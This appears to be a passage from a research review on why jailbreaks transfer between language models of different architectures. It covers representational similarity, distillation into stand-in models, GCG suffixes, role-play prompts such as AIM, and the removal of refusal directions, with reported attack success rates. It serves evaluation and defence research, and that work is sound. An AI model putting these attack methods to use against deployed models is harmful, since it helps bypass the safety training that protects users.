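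## Finding out why an attack transfers

Expert routing and recurrent memory may give some models weaknesses that others lack, but many jailbreaks work on models with different designs. An evaluator who knows why a jailbreak transfers can better guess whether it will work on a model that nobody has attacked yet.

An attack may transfer because models trained on large amounts of text come to represent the same inputs in similar ways, whatever their architecture, so an input that misleads one also misleads the others. Two models may also have the same weaknesses because they share training data or because one was fine-tuned or distilled from the other. Finally, an attack may exploit a particular mechanism, such as attention or expert routing, and work on any model that has it.

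Suppose an evaluator takes a jailbreak built on a Llama model and tries it on two targets, a recurrent model trained on Llama's answers and a dense transformer trained on unrelated text. If common origin explains transfer, the jailbreak should work better on the recurrent model. If the jailbreak exploits attention, it should work better on the transformer. If transfer happens because models converge on similar representations, the jailbreak should work better on whichever target represents text more like Llama does, and the evaluator would have to measure which one that is.

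The explanations overlap because shared training data may make two models' representations similar. A correlation between representational similarity and attack transfer is therefore consistent with both convergence and common origin.

### Similarity between models as a predictor

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* argues for convergence. An earlier version of the study, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), describes the experiments in detail. Angell, Brinkmann and He applied 33 existing jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The models are all text-only dense transformers from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families.

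They sampled ten replies to each prompt, and a language-model judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. A prompt's strength against a model is its average score, and its success is its highest score. A prompt that gets nine refusals and one reply scored 0.9 has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9.

To compare two models, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the model's activations at the last token, four fifths of the way through its layers, and found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. If G_A and G_B are the sets of all these neighbour links in models A and B, the similarity of the models is

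|G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|

A score of 0.28 means the models share about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, and 0.42 means they share about 59. Two random sets would share about one. Because the measure doesn't compare coordinates, it works for models with different tokenizers and activation spaces of different sizes. Researchers could also apply it to recurrent models.

For each pair of models, they then measured how well a prompt's strength against the source model predicted whether its success against the target model would reach 0.5. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful prompt was stronger on the source model than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. No pair of very similar models had a low AUROC, although some dissimilar pairs had a high one. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, AUROC rose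 more steadily with similarity.

AUROC measures how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts whether it succeeds on the target, not how many prompts transfer. If only ten prompts succeed on a target and those ten are the strongest on the source, the AUROC is 1 even though almost every prompt fails. The result shows that strength on one model better predicts success on another when the two are similar, but not that more attacks transfer between similar models.

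The study also counts each pair of models twice, once per direction. Both measures give the same value in either direction, so the 380 reported pairs include only 190 distinct ones. Only six of the models have at least 14 billion parameters, which makes 15 pairs, and three of those six are 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

In a talk on the study, Angell (2026) called the correlation loose and said that similarity might be a proxy for something else. Models from the same family were more similar, which he suggested might be because they share data or because developers distilled one from another. A listener objected that a Llama model represents harmless prompts in almost the same way before and after it learns to refuse, so two models can look nearly identical by this measure but respond very differently to an attack. Angell replied that using harmless prompts makes the test harder to pass,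 so any correlation is more convincing.

The later version of the study reports that persona jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers. It presents this as support for convergence, arguing that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers exploit the quirks of one model. But a cipher works only on a model that can decode it, and the judge gives a low score when a model misunderstands the request, so differences in ability could produce the same pattern. Personas don't always transfer either. According to Angell, a well-known role-play prompt called AIM worked very well on three to six of the 20 models and poorly on the rest.

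### Making models more similar by distillation

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by training a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts. They added 5,120 of the student's own refusals because fine-tuning can weaken refusal. The student never saw how the teacher responded to a harmful request.

Distillation between models from different families raised their similarity in all three pairs tested. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 when Qwen2.5-14B learned from Gemma-2-27B, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the two pairs of smaller models. Distillation within a family, from a larger Llama model to a smaller one, barely changed similarity.

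Jailbreaks that were strong against the student then succeeded more often against the teacher in all three pairs. This held for both the fixed set of prompts and the suffixes that the researchers optimized on the student using GCG. The increase was small for the smaller models and larger for the Gemma pair. It didn't closely follow the rise in similarity, and Angell and colleagues attribute this mismatch to measuring similarity at only one layer.

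The result for the fixed prompts needs careful reading. The prompts and the teacher stayed the same, and distillation changed only which prompts counted as strong against the student. That change alone can raise a transfer rate calculated over source successes.

Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to the AIM jailbreak prompt, with an average score of almost 0.9, while Llama-3.1-8B largely resisted it. After training on Llama's answers to harmless prompts, Qwen also resisted it much better. Prompts that fail on Llama therefore dropped out of the set that counted as strong against Qwen, which raises the measured transfer rate. The test with new suffixes is more informative because it used suffixes optimized separately on the student before and after distillation.

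Distillation may also copy a teacher's behaviour directly. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) studies subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's unwanted traits from harmless training text. If a student picks up its teacher's particular refusals and lapses this way, an attack's success on the student will predict its success on the teacher, whether or not overall similarity plays a part.

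A useful control would be to train the same student on an unrelated model's answers to the same prompts, then test transfer to the original teacher. If transfer rose by as much as before, the increase could not be due to the student becoming more like the teacher.

The practical risk for a defender is the same under either reading. Outsiders who can collect a model's harmless answers may be able to train a better stand-in for the model and optimize attacks on the stand-in. The result also matters for converted models such as Llamba, because training them to imitate a transformer may help attacks transfer even if the new layers would otherwise make transfer less likely.

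### Transfer within and between families

Two models share the closest common origin when one is fine-tuned from the other. *One Leak Away* (2025) used the internal representations of a pretrained model to predict which jailbreaks would work on fine-tuned versions of it. For a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that was not used to train the predictor, accuracy was about 75% or more from around the 15th layer onward. However, a fine-tuned model also keeps most of the pretrained model's representations, so this result can't separate common origin from convergence as the reason attacks transfer.

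Comparing model pairs within families with pairs between families does more to separate them. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) measured how often GCG suffixes transferred among 13 models and how similarly the models represented harmful prompts. Their main measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares which prompts each of two models represents as similar, and runs from 0 for unrelated structure to 1 for the same structure.

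Suffixes transferred more often between more similar models within a family, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between similarity and transfer, but the correlation was −0.34 for models from different families. Three other measures of similarity gave the same pattern, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 within families and −0.30 to −0.69 between them.

If similar representations were enough to make suffixes transfer, the correlation should be positive in both cases. The reversal suggests that something else families share, such as data, a tokenizer or safety training, matters more. This result doesn't necessarily contradict Angell and colleagues, who compared models on harmless prompts, used many written attacks and measured prediction instead of transfer rates. The figures also cover only three families and leave out models that Wertheizer and colleagues considered outliers. Even so, a team replacing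 a dense transformer with another developer's recurrent model is comparing across families, where similarity looks like a poor guide to how well suffixes transfer.

### Changing representations to block transfer

Wertheizer and colleagues attribute transfer to shared representations and built a defence, AnchorRep, on that basis. It trains a small add-on to a model's weights that moves the model's representations of harmful prompts away from those of another model, the anchor. The training uses 30 harmful prompts and no examples of attacks.

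The AnchorRep defence was tested on five dense transformers from four families, using GCG suffixes from 20 source models. Transferred suffixes succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on the defended models. The largest drop was on Mistral-7B, where the rate had been 36%. The defence also lowered success in 21 of 25 tests in which the attacker optimized directly against the defended model. It was less effective against TAP, an attack that rephrases the request. On Llama-3-8B, TAP's success rate fell only from 50% to 42%.

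The AnchorRep defence blocked suffixes from many source models even though each defended model had moved away from only one anchor. This result would be expected if the suffixes exploit a structure that all these models share, but also if the training just made the models refuse more. AnchorRep's training objective rewards moving harmful prompts towards the model's own refusal direction, and over-refusal rose by up to 7.7 percentage points on one test.

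Moving the model away from the anchor without the other parts of the objective also brought attack success close to zero, but it damaged the model's answers to harmless prompts. The attacks may therefore have failed because the model had become worse at answering any prompt. A better control would keep the rest of the objective and replace the anchor's representations with random ones. If attack success fell just as far, the drop could not be attributed to reduced similarity between the models.

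Scoring may also explain some of the drop. Wertheizer and colleagues read the defended models' apparently harmful replies by hand and discarded those with no usable content. Unless they were equally strict with the undefended models, the comparison favours the defence.

### What a suffix does to the refusal direction

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for something that successful suffixes have in common inside the model. They used GCG to build 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four dense transformers, then tried each suffix on the other requests. Let r be the model's refusal direction, a its activation vector for the plain request, and a_z the vector after adding suffix z. The push of the suffix is

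push(z) = a · r − a_z · r

A large push means the suffix has moved the model away from refusal. Ball and colleagues also measured how strongly the plain request's activations aligned with r and how far the suffix moved the activations in other directions.

Push predicted success on all four models and was the strongest predictor on three. On the fourth, Vicuna, how strongly the plain request pointed along r was a stronger predictor than push. With the other quantities held at their averages, increasing push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama-3.2-1B and 37 on Llama-2-7B. A suffix was only slightly more likely to work on a request similar in meaning to the one it was built for.

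These results mostly concern transfer between requests on one model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B. Suffixes built on Llama, the harder model to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. Push again predicted which Llama suffixes would work on Qwen, but too few Qwen suffixes worked on Llama for any predictor to be significant.

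They also ran a small causal test by rewarding push during the suffix search on Llama-3.2-1B. The success rate across requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings and fell below 1.4% at two others. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a vector from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make other, dissimilar classes less effective. This suggests that many attacks, not just suffixes, act on the same process inside a model.

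But this explains only part of why an attack transfers. If refusal depends on r, almost any successful jailbreak has to reduce the model's activation along r, but different jailbreaks can do this in different ways. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif found suffixes that do it in transformers by dominating attention, and these may not reduce the activation in a model without attention.

### Mapping a refusal direction into another architecture

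Bosco and Srinivasan tested whether models without attention have the same refusal direction as transformers. A refusal direction is defined in one model's activation space, so they had to fit a map between the spaces to compare the directions.

They first sent the same harmful and harmless prompts through both models and recorded the activations. Let X hold those of the source model, Llama-3.1-8B, with one row per prompt, and let Y hold the target's activations for the same prompts. They then looked for the rotation R that brings the two closest together:

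minimize ‖XR − Y‖², subject to RᵀR = I

Llama's refusal direction is its average activation on harmful prompts minus its average activation on harmless ones. The map R converts this into a direction in the target model's activation space. If the target refuses less when the researchers remove that direction from its activations, the direction plays the same role in both models.

They chose a rotation because it preserves lengths and angles. Suppose the directions for harmfulness and politeness are at right angles in Llama's activations. One rotation can match both directions if they are also at right angles in the target, but not if they are at 45 degrees. A more flexible map could stretch the space until they fit, so a match would be weaker evidence that the two models share a structure.

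| Target and site | Source | Unmodified | Mapped direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B (SSM) | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B (SSM) | Mistral-7B | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 (recurrent) | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2-7B (hybrid), Mamba output | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2-7B (hybrid), attention output | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

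The percentages are attack success rates on harmful requests. The Falcon-Mamba result is the clearest, because removing a random direction changed almost nothing. Removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction gave 41.5%, and removing the mapped direction worked about as well.

On RWKV-6, removing a random direction produced 29 points of the 52-point rise. Much of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model at that site, and only the remainder is evidence for a shared direction.

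Removing Llama's refusal direction from the hybrid Zamba2 had a large effect at the output of the Mamba layers and an inconclusive one at that of the attention layers. If refusal depended on attention, one would expect the direction to fit best at the attention layers. However, Zamba2 applies its attention blocks only at intervals among many Mamba layers, so removing a direction there changes less of the model.

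The refusal direction also transfers from SSMs to transformers. With a flexible map, removing Falcon-Mamba's direction from Llama raised attack success from 2.5% to 79.0%, while removing Llama's own direction raised it only to 50.5%. The difference between a model's own averages is evidently not always the best estimate of its refusal direction.

It also matters where researchers estimate the direction. Bosco and Srinivasan estimate it from a layer's output before that output is added to the residual stream. When they amplified this direction in Falcon-Mamba as a defence, prefix injection succeeded only 6% of the time. When they used a direction estimated from the residual stream, the measured success rate was 100%. In a related test, amplifying that kind of direction turned the model's replies into repetitive text, which the judge counted as compliance. Researchers who estimate the direction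 from the wrong place might mistakenly conclude that the two architectures don't share it.

A single direction does not account for every attack. After it was amplified, persona role-play still succeeded 30.0% of the time on Falcon-Mamba, down from 81.5%. Amplifying it did not lower the attack's success rate on Mistral-7B at all. Bosco and Srinivasan found that persona attacks required a second direction.

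### How much a shared direction explains

A rotation is a less demanding test than it may seem, because in 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million adjustable values. If both models strongly separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, the best-fitting rotation will tend to line up those separations, and Llama's refusal direction will then land near the target's even if the models share little else. The random control can't rule this out, because Bosco and Srinivasan made the random direction perpendicular to the target's refusal direction.

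Some of their other tests address the problem better. They trained a harm detector on one model and used a rotation to map it into another. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the detector's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.33. This control would be stricter if it matched each harmful prompt with a different harmful one, which would remove only the finer structure.

They also held out one category of harm at a time. Llama's mapped detector and Falcon-Mamba's own detector did well and badly on the same categories, falling to 0.75 and 0.78 on the hardest one. In another test, with only a few labelled prompts for Falcon-Mamba, the researchers compared a direction mapped from Llama with one estimated from those labels alone. On a category held out from both, the mapped direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 62.8% for the other. The models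 therefore seem to share more than a crude division between harmful and harmless.

Even if models share a direction, the same text may not move all of them along it. Removing a direction edits a model's activations directly, whereas a jailbreak has to change them through the text the model processes. This difference can affect transfer. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), attacks on internal representations jailbroke the language models they targeted but failed to transfer to others. The paper also proves, for a simple case, that two networks can produce the same outputs from the same inputs through different internal representations. An attack on the input would work on both, but an attack fitted to one network's representations might fail on the other.

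Researchers could test this across architectures by adding suffixes that work on Llama to requests for Falcon-Mamba and measuring Ball and colleagues' push along Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction. If the push were close to zero, the models would share a weakness that these suffixes exploit only in Llama. If the push were large and Falcon-Mamba still refused, the refusal direction would not be enough to explain refusal.

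The map adds little to what an attacker can already do. An attacker would need activations from both models to fit it and control of the target to use it, and with that access could estimate the target's own direction instead. The map is more useful to a defender, because the mapped detector needs fewer labelled examples.

Overlap in web training data could also produce a shared direction, since any model trained on this text could benefit from learning how harmful requests differ from harmless ones. Bosco and Srinivasan could detect harm inside five base Mamba models, which have had no safety training, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. Their mapping between models may therefore largely transfer a representation of harmfulness from pretraining, which safety training later connects to refusal.

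Separating the effect of data from that of architecture would take at least four models. Researchers could train a transformer and an SSM on one collection of text, train another of each on a second collection that doesn't overlap with the first, and give all four the same safety training. Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B could serve as the first pair. If jailbreaks and mapped directions transferred as well between models trained on different collections as between models trained on the same one, convergence would be the better explanation. Common origin would be the better explanation if they transferred well only between models trained on the same collection.

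Neither Angell and colleagues nor Bosco and Srinivasan tested an MoE model, although both methods would work on one. Mapping a refusal direction between the dense Qwen3-32B and the MoE Qwen3-30B-A3B would show whether expert layers change the direction within one model family.

### Matching patterns of transfer to explanations

Almost any single result fits more than one explanation, so an evaluator needs results from several targets and has to rule out the most likely alternative cause.

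| Pattern | Explanation it favours | Alternative to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| An attack transfers to a recurrent model trained on the source's answers but not to an unrelated transformer | Common origin | The recurrent model has weaker safety training |
| Transfer rises with similarity among models that share neither data nor architecture | Convergence | Similar models also have similar abilities |
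| An attack works only on models with a certain component, and blocking that component stops it | Shared mechanism | Blocking the component damages the model in general |
| Personas transfer but ciphers don't | Convergence, weakly | Some targets can't decode the cipher |
| A mapped refusal direction works on the target, but text built on the source doesn't | Convergence or common origin, for the direction only | The fitting procedure created the match |
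| Old inputs fail, but rerunning the method on the target succeeds | None by itself, since the models may share a weakness or have different ones | The old inputs failed because of the tokenizer |
| An attack transfers from a robust model to a weak one but not back | None | The weak model complies with most attacks |
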